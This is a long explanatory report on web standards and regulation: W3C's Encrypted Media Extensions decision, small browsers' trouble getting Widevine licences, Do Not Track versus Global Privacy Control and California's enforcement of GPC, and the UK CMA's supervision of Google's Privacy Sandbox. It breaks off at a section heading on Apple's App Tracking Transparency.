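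Berners-Lee overruled the objections in July 2017. EFF then filed the first appeal by a member against a decision by the Director, and enough members supported it to force a vote. In September, 108 members voted to uphold the decision, 57 voted against and 20 abstained. The decision was supported by 58% of those who took part, or 65% excluding abstentions, and fewer than half of all members took part. EFF had asked W3C to poll members on the covenant itself, but they voted only on the Director's decision. W3C published EME on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned the same day.

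Supporters of EME replied that copy protection would have continued without W3C. Copyright and Technology's *W3C Approves Encrypted Media Extensions as Web Standard* (2017) summarises their case, which assumed that Hollywood would keep using DRM for the foreseeable future. InfoQ (2017) noted that viewers would need plugins if browsers didn't support DRM. Berners-Lee argued that watching encrypted video was safer in a browser, which can restrict what the DRM module does, than in a separate app. He did not defend DRM in general. In W3C's *On EME in HTML5* (2017), he discussed problems with DRM and with the US law, and marked these views as personal.

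The supporters were almost certainly right about the market, since most browsers already used EME by the time of the vote and a rejection would have done little to stop it. But EFF had offered to accept EME if it came with the covenant, and the prediction about Hollywood is no argument against the covenant. W3C had defended EME as safer for users, and outsiders can test this claim only if they can examine the modules without fear of a lawsuit. W3C may not have been able to obtain the covenant, however, because its large corporate members rejected it and could have continued with EME as an informal agreement among themselves.

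### Small browsers that asked for a licence

Samuel Maddock spent two years building Metastream, a browser that let people in different places watch the same video in sync. It sent only playback information between viewers, so each of them still had to load the video from the streaming service. In *I tried creating a web browser, and Google blocked me*, Maddock recounts that he waited four months before Google refused to license Widevine for Metastream. He believed Google refused because the browser was open source.

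Google may have had a legitimate concern, because anyone can alter an open-source browser, perhaps to record films after the module has decrypted them. But Firefox is also open source, and it has Widevine. So does Waterfox, a much smaller browser that downloads the module by default.

Brave, a browser founded by the creator of JavaScript, eventually got Widevine too, but its chief technology officer complained that Google was "stalling us for no communicated-to-us reason". Maddock also lists ElectronPlayer, Fenêtre and Wexond as projects that received no response. Microsoft's process for PlayReady was more predictable, with a 22-day timetable, but the company charged $10,000 in advance, plus 35 cents per copy if developers sold their software. A volunteer with a free browser might have no revenue to cover the advance fee.

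Popularity hasn't been enough to get a licence either. The Zen browser had more than nine million downloads when SlashGear's *Many People Are Switching To This Web Browser* reported that it was still waiting for Google's approval. Floorp's Japanese developers originally ruled out a licence because, according to *DRM (Video Playing Issue)*, it would cost at least $5,000 and their group wasn't commercial. They have since contacted Google, but they tell users in *DRM (Media Playback Issues)* that they can't promise approval or give a date.

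Most of these accounts come from developers whom Google turned down or kept waiting, so they don't show how many others it accepted. Google may also have been slow to answer because it lacked staff, not because it planned to hurt competitors. Either way, the developers of small browsers depended on Google's decision, and they had no working group in which to object and no Director to appeal to.

The dependence continues after a browser gets its licence. *DRM Announcements*, DRM supplier Axinom's notices to its customers, gives the timetable for a recent Widevine update. Google scheduled the new module for Chrome on 28 October 2025 and for other browsers built on Chrome's open-source code on 15 November. All earlier modules were to stop working on 20 January 2026. Google chose these dates for its rivals as well as for itself, though the 18-day delay probably did them little harm and DRM owners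 have good reasons to retire old modules.

### What public authorities did

W3C standards are voluntary, so no public authority had to approve EME. Legislators had already created the legal risk for researchers, in 1998 in the United States and in 2001 in the European Union. The US Librarian of Congress can grant three-year exemptions from the US law, Section 1201. The early ones for security research were narrow, covering copy-protected CDs in 2006 and video games in 2010, and the first broad one came in 2015. That exemption makes EFF's warning less alarming for US researchers, but it doesn't let them distribute tools for bypassing DRM, and it can lapse. EFF also backed a lawsuit to overturn Section 1201, but a US appeals court rejected its main free-speech challenge in 2024.

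A small browser developer would struggle to challenge a refusal under competition law. Hydrolevel and Indian Head won because competitors had acted together through a standards body, but Google decides alone who may use Widevine. US courts rarely force a company to deal with a competitor. European law can require a dominant company to do so, but usually only if the competitor cannot manage without what it is asking for. Google could reply that Microsoft also licenses a module. The lawsuit would also cost a small developer far more than Microsoft's $10,000 fee. Neither Maddock nor Floorp mentions a complaint to a competition authority. Maddock asked readers for help and considered turning Metastream into a browser extension, which would have had to be listed in Google's Chrome Web Store.

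## Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control: a privacy signal with and without law

W3C spent more than seven years trying to standardise Do Not Track, a privacy setting that depended on advertising companies' cooperation, but few cooperated. In 2020 a different group released a nearly identical signal, Global Privacy Control (GPC). California requires businesses to honour GPC, and its regulators have penalised several that didn't.

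When someone opens a news page, the browser requests the article from the publisher, then images and scripts from advertising companies. An advertising company can recognise the same browser on thousands of sites, often with a cookie (a small file that the browser stores and sends back), and build a profile of what its user reads and buys. Each request also carries headers, short lines of text with details such as the user's language. The browser adds the header "DNT: 1" if Do Not Track is on, and "Sec-GPC: 1" if GPC is on. For GPC, it also sets a value that scripts on the page can read.

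Neither signal blocks anything. The browser still sends the request, and the company that receives it decides what to do. W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* gave sites a way to reply that they honoured the signal, but users could not check whether the reply was true.

### The FTC's proposal and the W3C group

In December 2010 the FTC published a preliminary staff report that suggested a Do Not Track setting in browsers. The name recalled the US Do Not Call list for telemarketing, but the FTC's *The Do Not Track Option* explained that the government would not have to compile a list. The advertising industry had long argued that it could police itself, but Singel (2010), in *FTC Backs ‘Do Not Track’ Browser Setting*, reported that the agency said those efforts hadn't worked. In a passage reprinted in ISOC Live's *FTC proposes ‘Do Not Track’ button for browsers*, the staff still wrote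 that the setting could come from legislation, which Congress never passed, or "potentially through robust, enforceable self-regulation".

Firefox added the Do Not Track setting in 2011, and the other big browsers followed. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of US advertising trade bodies, promised that its members would honour the setting if users had chosen it deliberately.

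Someone still had to decide what honouring the signal meant. W3C had set up a working group of browser makers, advertising companies, privacy advocates and academics in September 2011. One of the group's documents specified the signal, which was easy. The other, W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), set out what a site had to do on receiving it. Its editors over the years included employees of Google and of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group. Under the group's charter, the signal's specification could advance to the later stages only with consensus on the second document, so a dispute over the meaning of "tracking" could hold up both.

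Privacy advocates wanted the signal to stop companies from collecting a person's browsing history across sites. A company that keeps this history can leak it, hand it to the police or find a new use for it later. Advertisers were willing to stop using the history to choose advertisements, but they wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as market research, counting views and catching fraud. Critics called this position "Do Not Target". The advertisers argued that free websites depended on advertising income.

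The group also disagreed about large websites. Its drafts put few limits on sites that users visited on purpose, so Google could still record searches on its own pages, while a small advertising company that appeared only on other people's pages would lose most of its data. The small companies had a fair complaint, and app developers later made a similar one about Apple's definition of tracking. But applying the same rules to both kinds of company would have meant either restricting ordinary record-keeping by every shop and newspaper or letting the small advertising companies collect data as before.

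### Microsoft's default and the advertisers' departure

In May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. The company argued that people should not have to go looking for privacy, and that anyone who preferred personalised advertisements could switch the signal off. It later added a notice to the Windows 8 setup screens, but the browser still sent the signal for users who accepted the recommended settings.

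The advertisers replied that a default chosen by Microsoft did not express any user's preference. They had promised to honour deliberate choices, presumably expecting few people to make one, and now stood to lose data on a large share of the public. In October 2012 the DAA announced that its members need not honour signals that a browser maker had set. Roy Fielding, an Adobe scientist who edited the signal's specification, wrote a change that made Apache, a widely used web server, discard the signal from Internet Explorer 10. Other Apache developers soon disabled the change.

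W3C's draft required the signal to reflect the user's own choice, so the advertisers were right about the text. But a user who had never opened the settings menu hadn't agreed to tracking either. Microsoft also had a commercial motive. It earned much less from advertising than Google did, so a default that damaged the whole market would have hurt Google more.

In July 2013 the group's chairs rejected the advertisers' proposal for the compliance document. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher and one of the most active privacy advocates, resigned that month because he saw no prospect of agreement. The DAA left in September and said it no longer believed the group could produce a workable solution.

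From 2014, California required websites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track but did not require any particular response, and many wrote that they ignored it. A company that promised to honour the signal and then failed to could face an FTC case for deception, a risk it could avoid by openly refusing. Yahoo stopped honouring the signal in 2014 and Twitter in 2017. Microsoft stopped turning it on by default in 2015, but by then it was too late to regain advertisers' support.

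The group spent its last years trying to show that the signal could manage the consent that European privacy law requires, according to W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group*. W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019. A W3C colleague, emailing with Fielding about the wording of the final note, said this was because too few sites were willing to adopt the specification and browser makers had stopped developing it. Apple removed the setting from Safari the same year because sites could use it to help recognise a browser. Google kept it, and a slide in Zimmeck's *Background and Development of Global Privacy Control* (2026) shows it still in Chrome in July 2026.

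### Global Privacy Control

California's 2018 privacy act gave residents the right to tell a business not to sell their personal information. To use that right, people had to find the opt-out link on every site they visited, so the attorney general's regulations, in force from August 2020, required businesses to accept a browser signal as a valid request. GPC's developers announced their signal two months later.

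W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025) lists editors who have come from Wesleyan University, Consumer Reports, the browser companies Brave and DuckDuckGo, The Washington Post and The New York Times. Some of these organizations had commercial interests in the signal too. Brave and DuckDuckGo compete with Chrome by offering more privacy, and a newspaper can still use its own readers' data when outside advertising companies can't. From 2021 until early 2025, another early editor, Ashkan Soltani, ran the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy), which now enforces the signal. Advertising companies that opposed the signal might well call this capture, although the regulations already required businesses to honour browser signals before GPC appeared.

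In 2020, voters extended the act, starting in January 2023, to cover "sharing", which means passing on data so that others can target advertisements across sites. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) would keep the duty, which applies to the browser and to any profile linked to it. If the user is logged in, the business must also apply the opt-out to the account. It may ask the user to make an exception, but it can't treat the request as invalid in the meantime.

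The rules also address the dispute over defaults. In California, the maker of the browser or other tool must tell users clearly that the signal opts them out of sale and sharing. Colorado does not accept a signal that is on by default in a preinstalled browser, but accepts one from a browser that people install because its maker advertises this protection. Under that rule, Brave's default would count but Internet Explorer's would not.

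### Enforcement

California's first public settlement under the act, in August 2022, was with Sephora, a cosmetics retailer. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that Sephora let other companies track its online customers in return for advertising and analytics services. This counted as a sale even though Sephora received no cash. Sephora had told customers that it did not sell their data. It also ignored GPC and failed to correct the violations within the 30 days the law then allowed. It paid $1.2 million without admitting liability.

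CalPrivacy has since brought similar cases. *Reducing Friction in the Exercise of Privacy Rights* (Anderson and McCulloh, 2026) lists settlements with the retailer Tractor Supply and the ticketing company PlayOn Sports, both of which had failed to honour GPC. In November 2026 the vehicle maker Polaris agreed to pay $910,986. According to *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026), Polaris had ignored browser signals, and its "Decline All" button set off a Meta tracker.

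Days later, the agency fined Hertz $1.55 million and ordered it to test its opt-outs every quarter on different browsers and devices. CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) also describes an order that bars Filson, a clothing retailer, from selling data from customers' devices to advertising technology companies, or sharing it with them, until it can certify that it complies. The agency fined Filson only $217,987 because it couldn't afford a multi-million-dollar fine, but the order may well cost it more than that. In all of these cases the state pursued the businesses that sent data to advertising companies, not the companies that received it.

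### Browsers in late 2026

In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 566, the Opt Me Out Act, a year after vetoing a similar bill, as TrueVault notes. He had objected to the earlier bill's coverage of mobile operating systems. From 1 January 2027, every desktop and phone browser must offer an opt-out signal, though it doesn't have to be on by default (CalPrivacy's *California’s Opt Me Out Act* (2026) gives the details for consumers). The bill's text in GovBuddy's *AB 566* exempts a browser maker from liability if a website ignores the signal.

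In April 2026, Brave, DuckDuckGo and Firefox had GPC built in, while Chrome and Edge users needed an extension, according to Cookiebot's *The New Browser Setting That Could Quietly Dismantle Your Marketing Data* (2026). Apple added GPC to a test version of Safari in November. Heer's *Safari 27.3 Adds Support for Global Privacy Control* (2026) found that it worked but that Apple had put the checkbox in the "Advanced" tab, away from its own anti-tracking features. Apple may have to move the checkbox, because AB 566 requires a setting that a reasonable person can easily find.

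Google's progress is less clear. In January, Czarnecki (2026) proposed in *Intent to Prototype* to build GPC into Chromium, the open-source code that Chrome and Edge are based on. Windows Report's *Google Chrome catches up on Global Privacy Control* found that the work was on Chrome's public list but had no release date.

On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) proposed regulations that would recognise GPC by name and require businesses to honour a signal before they load trackers that sell or share data. The public can comment until 20 January 2027. In August 2026, W3C was still reviewing GPC and had not approved it as a standard, although businesses were already paying fines for ignoring the signal.

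### How many sites comply

W3C TAG's *WG New Spec* (2026) reports that more than 385,000 websites declare that they honour GPC. It also quotes Amazon's disclosure of about 349.5 million advertising opt-out requests in 2025, most of them from visits with GPC already on. These figures show that the signal is in use, but they don't prove that the websites declaring support comply with it.

*Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) measured behaviour on the 25,000 most popular sites. The number that honoured GPC tripled from 235 in November 2022 to 715 in January 2023, and reached 814 by November 2023. Between the first two measurements, the amended law took effect and ended the guaranteed 30 days for correcting violations, while the signal stayed the same. But 814 sites is only about 3% of the sample, and the law surely applies to more than that, though not to every site. Around the time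 the law changed, some sites also removed their manual opt-out links, and most of those then offered no way to opt out.

The most detailed recent test is *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026). In late 2025, Aziz and Wilson visited 7,896 popular sites from California internet addresses, first without an opt-out and then with several kinds, including GPC. Many sites record a visitor's choice in a short code called a consent string, in a format set by the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an industry body. Of the 1,092 sites that used the IAB's newer format, 47% recorded an opt-out when they received GPC. Another team had found only 15% in April 2024, on a different sample. The figure for the older format was also 47%, within the 12.5% to 50% range reported by earlier studies.

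Recording the choice sometimes had little effect. Depending on the method of opting out, between 29% and 38% of the sites that had loaded tracking pixels (invisible images used to follow visitors) loaded at least as many afterward. In the visits without an opt-out, 83% of advertisers never received a consent string, so they probably had no working channel for learning of an opt-out. Opting out through a site's own privacy banner passed the choice on more reliably than GPC did. Privacy advocates and small browsers wrote the signal that reaches the website, but the advertising industry wrote the format that is supposed to carry it further, and much of the information is lost at that stage.

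Some of this tracking may be legal, because a site can still send data to a contractor that is barred from using it for its own purposes, and outsiders can't see the contracts. The same caution applies to a March 2026 audit of 7,634 sites, which found that Google ignored GPC in 86% of cases (Rijo, 2026, in *Explaining GPC*).

### How much credit the law deserves

GPC is a narrower request than Do Not Track was. It lets companies collect data for their own use and restricts only sale and sharing, which California had already defined, so its designers never had to negotiate a meaning for "tracking" with advertisers. They also released a working signal before they took it to W3C. Websites had better tools by then because many had bought consent software to comply with European privacy law. Software from one supplier, OneTrust, was on 18% of the sites that Aziz and Wilson successfully visited.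 A change by a supplier that large can make hundreds of sites comply at once, which might explain part of the jump in January 2023.

GPC has also cost advertisers little so far. Cookiebot said in April 2026 that it affected a relatively small share of website traffic. The advertisers abandoned Do Not Track, by contrast, after Microsoft threatened to turn it on for a large part of the public. If many Chrome and Safari users turn GPC on in 2027, businesses will have much more to gain from ignoring it.

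Still, the best evidence points to the law as the main difference. Gilbert (2026), in *What to expect when you're expecting the Global Privacy Control*, counts 23 US states with comprehensive privacy laws, and more than half of them require or at least recommend honouring such signals. Senator Ron Wyden complained in August 2026 that many businesses ignore GPC when a visitor's internet address appears to be outside a state that requires them to honour it, according to MediaPost's *Many Businesses 'Selectively Ignore' Universal Opt-Outs, Senator Wyden Says* (2026). If Wyden is right, these businesses have the software to comply and use it only where they think they must. AB 566 would then help people nationwide less than The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025) hopes, because people in other states would get the setting but businesses might still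 ignore their signal.

Do Not Track, the older signal, can also have legal force. In 2023 a Berlin court ruled that LinkedIn could not tell users it ignored Do Not Track signals, because under EU law such a signal can be a valid objection to the use of their data.

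## Google's Privacy Sandbox under the UK competition authority

In January 2020 Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop supporting third-party cookies within two years. Advertising companies use these cookies to follow people from one website to another. Google planned to replace them with its own set of browser tools, the Privacy Sandbox. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) intervened while the tools were still drafts, and in February 2022 it accepted legally binding commitments from Google on how the company would develop them. Google never removed the cookies. On 17 October 2025 the CMA released Google from the commitments, and Google announced the same day that it was retiring the main tools.

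### How third-party cookies track people

A first-party cookie comes from the website the user is visiting, while a third-party cookie comes from another company with content on the page, such as an advert or a video player. Suppose a woman looks at hiking boots in an online shop, and an advertising company that works with the shop stores a cookie with the identifier 8F3 in her browser. The next day she opens an article on a newspaper's website that uses the same advertising company. Her browser sends the cookie back, and the company recognises 8F3 as the browser that looked at boots. It can pay more to show her a boot advert and check later whether she bought a pair. It can also add the article to its record of pages opened in that browser.

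Apple's Safari has blocked all third-party cookies by default since March 2020, and Mozilla's Firefox began blocking cookies from known trackers in 2019. Neither company waited for the advertising industry to accept a replacement. Google argued that blocking alone would reduce the income of free websites and drive advertising companies to fingerprinting, or recognising a browser by its fonts, screen size and other settings. Google also sold advertising on many of those websites, so it had more to lose than Apple or Mozilla.

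### One advert in the Privacy Sandbox

Google's three main tools were Protected Audience (originally FLEDGE), Attribution Reporting and Topics. In the version outlined in the CMA's *Decision to accept commitments offered by Google* (2022), the boot advert would have reached the same woman like this:

1. She looks at the boots. The shop, or the advertising company acting for it, asks Chrome to put her browser in an "interest group" of people who viewed them. Chrome stores the group on her own device, together with the company's code for deciding how much to bid.
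2. She opens the newspaper's website, which has a space for an advert. Protected Audience holds an auction inside her browser. Chrome runs the bidding code of each eligible interest group and applies the newspaper's rules for choosing a winner.
3. The boot advert wins. Chrome displays it in a sealed frame, so the newspaper cannot read what is inside and learn that she wants boots.
4. She clicks on the advert, and Attribution Reporting stores a record of the click in her browser. When she buys the boots two days later, Chrome matches the purchase to the click. After a delay it reports a sale to the newspaper and the shop without identifying her. Chrome replaces a certain proportion of these reports with random data, so nobody can rely on any single one.

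Topics was meant to help advertisers reach people who had never visited their websites. Each week Chrome would work out a user's top five interests from a public list of 350. When an advertising company on a web page asked for them, Chrome would reveal one topic for each of the last three weeks. Three topics can form at most 350 × 350 × 350 combinations, or about 43 million, but they are much less useful for singling people out than that number suggests because so many people share the popular topics. Chrome would also give different websites different topics from the top five, and sometimes a random one, to make it harder for two sites to work out that they had the same visitor. A company that asked every week would still learn a little more each time.

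Advertising companies would have learned much less about individuals from these tools than from cookies. Chrome would also have taken over several of their tasks by keeping the records, running the auction and producing the reports.

### Objections from privacy reviewers

Topics replaced an earlier Google proposal called FLoC, which would have sorted people into groups with similar browsing habits. Rival browser makers refused to adopt FLoC, partly because a person's group number could help companies fingerprint them. Google estimated that FLoC revealed about 16 bits of information about a browser, enough to divide people into some 65,000 groups, and that one topic revealed about 8 bits, enough for 256 groups.

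Despite this improvement, W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews new web features, asked Google in January 2023 not to take Topics any further, saying it would preserve much of the existing surveillance. Apple's browser engineers and Mozilla also opposed it. Mozilla engineer Martin Thomson argued that even if Topics protected the average user, it could still expose people with unusual interests. Google switched Topics on in Chrome later that year anyway, since it did not need W3C's approval to change its own browser.

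Safari and Firefox already blocked most cross-site tracking, so their users would have disclosed more with Topics than without it. But Topics would have revealed much less about Chrome users than the cookies it was supposed to replace. The objections therefore gave Apple and Mozilla a good reason to reject Topics, but gave Google a weaker reason to keep cookies.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, also had doubts. In April 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported on a draft in which ICO staff wrote that companies could exploit gaps in Google's tools to keep identifying people. But when Google announced three months later that it would not remove third-party cookies after all, the ICO said it was disappointed, so it evidently preferred imperfect tools without cookies to no change.

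### What worried the CMA

The CMA opened its investigation on 7 January 2021, after receiving complaints from the Movement for an Open Web, a campaign group formerly called Marketers for an Open Web, and from others. The CMA thought Google probably dominated the UK browser market, since Chrome accounted for around half or more of all page views. Google also had more than 90% of the UK market for publisher ad serving, the software that fills the advertising space on a website.

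The CMA's first concern, similar to the small advertising companies' complaint about Do Not Track, was that Google's rivals would lose the ability to track people while Google kept it. If the woman had searched for boots on Google and watched reviews of them on YouTube, Google could still use this information to sell advertising on its own sites. The newspaper would know only which of its articles she had read. Advertisers would then have a reason to move their money from the newspaper to Google.

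The second concern was self-preferencing. Chrome would run auctions in which Google's own advertising businesses took part. Google could design the auctions to suit those businesses, and outsiders could not check whether it had. The third concern was that Chrome's users might have little choice over how Google used their data for advertising. Google had not decided whether people could turn third-party cookies back on, or how much control they would have over the new tools.

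The CMA also suspected that Google had abused its position simply by announcing its plans. Publishers and advertising companies had to decide whether to keep investing in systems that Google intended to switch off within two years, without knowing what would replace them. The CMA wrote of an "asymmetry of information", in which Google knew far more than anyone else about the criteria it would use to choose between designs and the evidence on how well each design worked. Other companies also distrusted Google's stated intentions, because it had so much to gain and nobody independent was checking.

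All of these views were preliminary, and because the CMA accepted commitments, it never decided whether Google had broken the law.

### The commitments of February 2022

Google (2022) committed to judging its designs by five published criteria: privacy, competition in digital advertising, effects on publishers and advertisers, user experience, and technical feasibility and cost. It had to publish its timetable, consult the companies affected, and explain every quarter what it had done about their comments. It had to consider reasonable suggestions but could reject them.

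The CMA was able to monitor the Privacy Sandbox unusually closely while Google was still developing it. Google had to meet the CMA at least once a month, tell it about important changes and seek its agreement on the design of any significant test. If they could not settle a disagreement within 20 working days, the CMA could take steps to reopen the case. The CMA worked with the ICO throughout, so that Google could not improve either competition or privacy by weakening the other.

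Before removing third-party cookies, Google had to give the CMA 60 days' notice, which the CMA could extend to 120. If Google had not resolved the CMA's concerns by the end of this standstill period, the CMA could resume its investigation and order Google to delay the removal. The CMA did not have a veto, because it would still have needed legal grounds for such an order, but it could act before publishers lost any money. The French and Italian authorities, by contrast, fined Apple years after it had introduced a privacy prompt for apps.

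Google also promised not to design or use the tools in a way that distorted competition in favour of its own advertising business. If Chrome removed a function, Google's advertising products had to lose it too. Chrome staff could use confidential information from a publisher or an advertising company only for the purpose for which they had received it.

The commitments also set separate limits on how Google could use data once Chrome stopped supporting third-party cookies. Google would not be allowed to use people's Chrome browsing history, or the data that websites collect through Google Analytics, to track them for advertising anywhere. It also could not use personal data from its own services for adverts on other companies' websites. But it could still use a person's YouTube history to choose adverts on YouTube, so the limits would have reduced the CMA's first concern without removing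 it. Chrome never stopped supporting third-party cookies, so the limits never took effect.

Google had to pay for a monitoring trustee that the CMA approved. It chose ING Bank, which started in March 2022 and hired the consultancy S-RM as its technical adviser that September. The trustee's tasks included reviewing logs of who had looked at sensitive data, records of how Google had applied the criteria to key design decisions, and the rules for contact between Chrome and advertising staff. According to the CMA's *Investigation into Google’s ‘Privacy Sandbox’ browser changes*, the trustee raised no concerns in its first report and had reported no breach by early 2025. The CMA concluded that Google had complied from April to September 2024. The commitments were due to last six years and did not cover the separate version of the Privacy Sandbox for Android phones.

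### Testing the tools

Google and the CMA developed a framework for testing the tools, and the CMA wrote guidance for other companies wanting to take part. Google built the test into Chrome. From November 2023 it labelled randomly chosen browsers so that companies could treat them differently, and from January 2024 it disabled cookies in some of them. The CMA stressed at the time that this was a test, not the start of the removal of cookies.

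The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) reports that about 1% of Chrome traffic kept third-party cookies and served as the benchmark. Another 0.75% had the new tools but no cookies, and 0.25% had neither. In a further 7.5%, the cookies still worked, but companies in the test were supposed to ignore them and use the new tools. Companies could choose which groups to use. Google tested its open-web advertising businesses between January and March 2024, and most others tested later, up to June. The CMA received reports from 25 businesses, including Google, publishers, and companies that buy or sell advertising space. Academics had worked on some of the reports.

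The clearest result was a fall in revenue per impression, which is what a publisher earns each time an advert appears. All ten outside testers that supplied comparable figures found a fall, and the median was 30%. At that rate, a newspaper that had earned £5 from a thousand adverts would have earned £3.50.

| Measure | Change without cookies but with the new tools |
|---|---|
| Publisher revenue per impression, ten outside testers | Median fall of 30%, range about 20% to 50% |
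| Publisher revenue per impression, Google Ad Manager | Fall of 27% |
| Publisher revenue per impression, Google AdSense | Fall of 15% |
| Advertisers' spending through Google's Display & Video 360 | Fall of 14% |
| Advertisers' spending through Google Ads | Fall of 11% |
| YouTube advertising revenue | Fall of 10% to 20% |
| Google Search advertising revenue | Fall of 0% to 10% |

The last two rows come from a separate Google test of Attribution Reporting, the only one of the three tools that Google meant to use on its own sites. They support the CMA's first concern, though less strongly for YouTube than for Search. Google's measurements of sales were also more accurate on its own sites, where 15% of Search campaigns and 25% of YouTube campaigns had errors above 20%. For adverts on other companies' websites, two of Google's three products had errors that large in more than two-thirds of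 campaigns, even when Google counted only sales that followed a click.

In Google's test, the tools reduced the revenue loss for publishers using Ad Manager by 13 percentage points. A group of academics working with an advertising company found a much smaller benefit, about 3%, after allowing for adverts that never appeared because the new auctions were too slow. In tests by companies that buy advertising, the tools increased the delay by 19% to about 200%.

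The loss of 30% is a rough estimate, and some of the test's flaws exaggerated it. Few companies had adapted to the new tools, so there were fewer bidders than there would have been after a full switch. Advertisers could also move their budgets to the 99% of browsers that still had cookies, which they could not have done once Chrome removed cookies for everyone. Other flaws hid part of the loss. Some bidding software had been trained on cookie data, some sellers managed to put identifiers back into the auctions, and several companies excluded adverts that the tools could not yet handle. The CMA therefore treated the results as indicative. Still, every comparable tester reported a fall, so it is very likely that publishers would have suffered a substantial loss in the short term.

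Two outside companies also found that the share of their spending going through Google's selling platforms roughly tripled. Almost none of Google's competitors could yet run Protected Audience auctions on a large scale, and testers said that adapting to the tool was much more costly and complex for them. The CMA thought this effect would shrink as more companies adopted the tool.

### How the plan ended

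In April 2024, Google postponed the removal of third-party cookies for the third time, to early 2025. On 22 July 2024, the day it published the results of its combined test, Google abandoned the removal. It proposed instead to show every Chrome user a prompt asking whether to keep third-party cookies. The CMA replied in September that this still raised competition concerns, because many users might choose not to keep them, and began to negotiate new commitments with Google. In its report for the last quarter of 2024, Google told developers that it would continue to offer the Privacy Sandbox tools and invest in them.

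On 22 April 2025 Google dropped the prompt as well. It would leave Chrome's cookie settings as they were, so users who wanted to block third-party cookies would have to find the option themselves. Two weeks later it asked the CMA to release it from the commitments.

The CMA (2025) consulted on the request in June and July and received fifteen responses, all against release. The respondents included advertising technology companies, publishers and associations. Many feared that Google would change its mind once it was no longer being monitored. Others thought it could restrict tracking in less obvious ways, such as by steering people towards Chrome's private "Incognito" mode. Seven wanted to keep at least the ban on discrimination in some form. The CMA's summary includes no argument that Google should go ahead with removing the cookies.

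The CMA expected no harm from the new tools because they were unimportant. One association called this reasoning circular, arguing that the tools were unimportant only because the commitments had restrained Google. The CMA answered that nobody needed the tools while cookies remained, and that the tools worked less well than cookies. Fewer than 20% of websites had adopted Protected Audience auctions. The CMA's answer is convincing for the tools as they stood in 2025, but it does not show what Google would have built without supervision.

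The CMA needed reasonable grounds to believe that its original concerns no longer arose, not certainty that they could never return. It relied on Google's public announcement and on letters in which Google said that it had no plans to change the cookie settings or to promote Incognito mode for everyday browsing. Google kept the right to act on specific privacy and security problems. The CMA noted that it could fine a company for giving it false information, but a later change of plan would not make Google's statements false. Google could now remove cookies without giving the CMA 60 days' notice.

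An advertising technology company told the CMA that it understood Google had refused to agree new commitments, and that releasing Google from its existing ones would look like a surrender. The CMA replied that the negotiations had been about the prompt, which Google had since dropped.

Google told the CMA a week before the release that it would retire Topics, Protected Audience and Attribution Reporting, along with a feature for hiding users' internet addresses. It told the public on the day of the release and blamed low adoption. Some companies had spent heavily preparing for these tools. Part of the work has continued at W3C, where employees of Google, Mozilla and Meta have been writing a draft standard for measuring the performance of adverts.

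### Why Google kept the cookies

The CMA credits the commitments with preventing Google from designing the tools to favour its own advertising business. The record partly supports this. Google published its criteria, tested the tools in public and submitted to inspection by an outside trustee, none of which it had offered before the CMA intervened. But the data limits never took effect, and advertising companies never had to depend on the tools. The commitments therefore provided good oversight of the design stage, but nobody can say whether they would have protected competition once companies had switched to the tools.

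From a privacy standpoint, the commitments can be judged less favourably, because they required Google to weigh publishers' revenue alongside privacy and to compare its tools with the tracking they were supposed to reduce. A tool that reveals less about people will usually be worth less to advertisers, so the tests were likely to produce evidence for keeping third-party cookies. When Google postponed removing the cookies in April 2024, it said that the CMA needed time to review that evidence. Chrome's users were left without the default blocking that Safari had offered since 2020. The ICO could do little about this, because UK law requires websites to ask for consent to such cookies but does not require browsers to block them.

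However, the commitments did not forbid the removal. Google could have started the standstill period but never did. Starting it would have required the CMA to explain which concerns remained and whether they justified reopening the case.

Google may also have had financial reasons. Its tests showed that blocking cookies would reduce its revenue on other companies' websites and on YouTube, a loss that Apple and Mozilla had hardly faced when they blocked them. Google also had legal reasons for caution. On 17 April 2025 a US federal judge ruled that it had illegally monopolised two markets for advertising technology, and Google dropped the prompt five days later. A change that hurt its advertising competitors would have been awkward to defend then. The timing suggests a connection, but Google did not give the ruling as its reason.

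The commitments probably mattered mostly because they affected these incentives. Without supervision, Google might have accepted some lost revenue in return for weaker rivals. The commitments were designed to deny it that advantage, which would have left it with the lost revenue and little benefit. If so, the CMA prevented a harmful version of the change, but neither it nor the ICO had the power to make Google carry out a better one.

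### The CMA's powers now

Google's old commitments cannot come back automatically. One publisher suggested thresholds that would restore them if Google restricted cookies again, but the CMA answered that it had no legal means of setting any. To act again, the CMA would have to open a new case under the Competition Act 1998. It could issue temporary orders during the investigation, accept new commitments or, if it found an infringement, impose a fine with the same 10% ceiling as the European Commission's.

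The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also lets the CMA designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then impose rules on its conduct there, without first proving that it has broken the law. The CMA designated Google in general search and search advertising on 10 October 2025, a week before it released Google from the commitments. On 22 October it designated Google's mobile platform, which includes Chrome on Android phones. The CMA could therefore write rules for Chrome on those phones fairly quickly if Google tried to restrict tracking there. Neither designation covers Chrome on desktop computers. To impose rules there, the CMA would need a new designation, which can take nine months to investigate, or a new case under the 1998 Act.

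## Apple's App Tracking Transparency and the European competition authorities

On 26 April 2021, while the CMA was still investigating Google's plans for Chrome, Apple began requiring iPhone and iPad apps to ask permission before they tracked people across other companies' apps and websites. Apple alone wrote the rule, called App Tracking Transparency (ATT), and enforces it through its control of the App Store. Apple also sells advertising but does not use the ATT prompt for it. The French competition authority fined Apple €150 million over ATT in March 2025, and the Italian authority fined it about €98.6 million that December. The German authority settled its case in August 2026 without a fine. The settlement included a new design for the prompt, which reached users in October.

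### What the prompt controls

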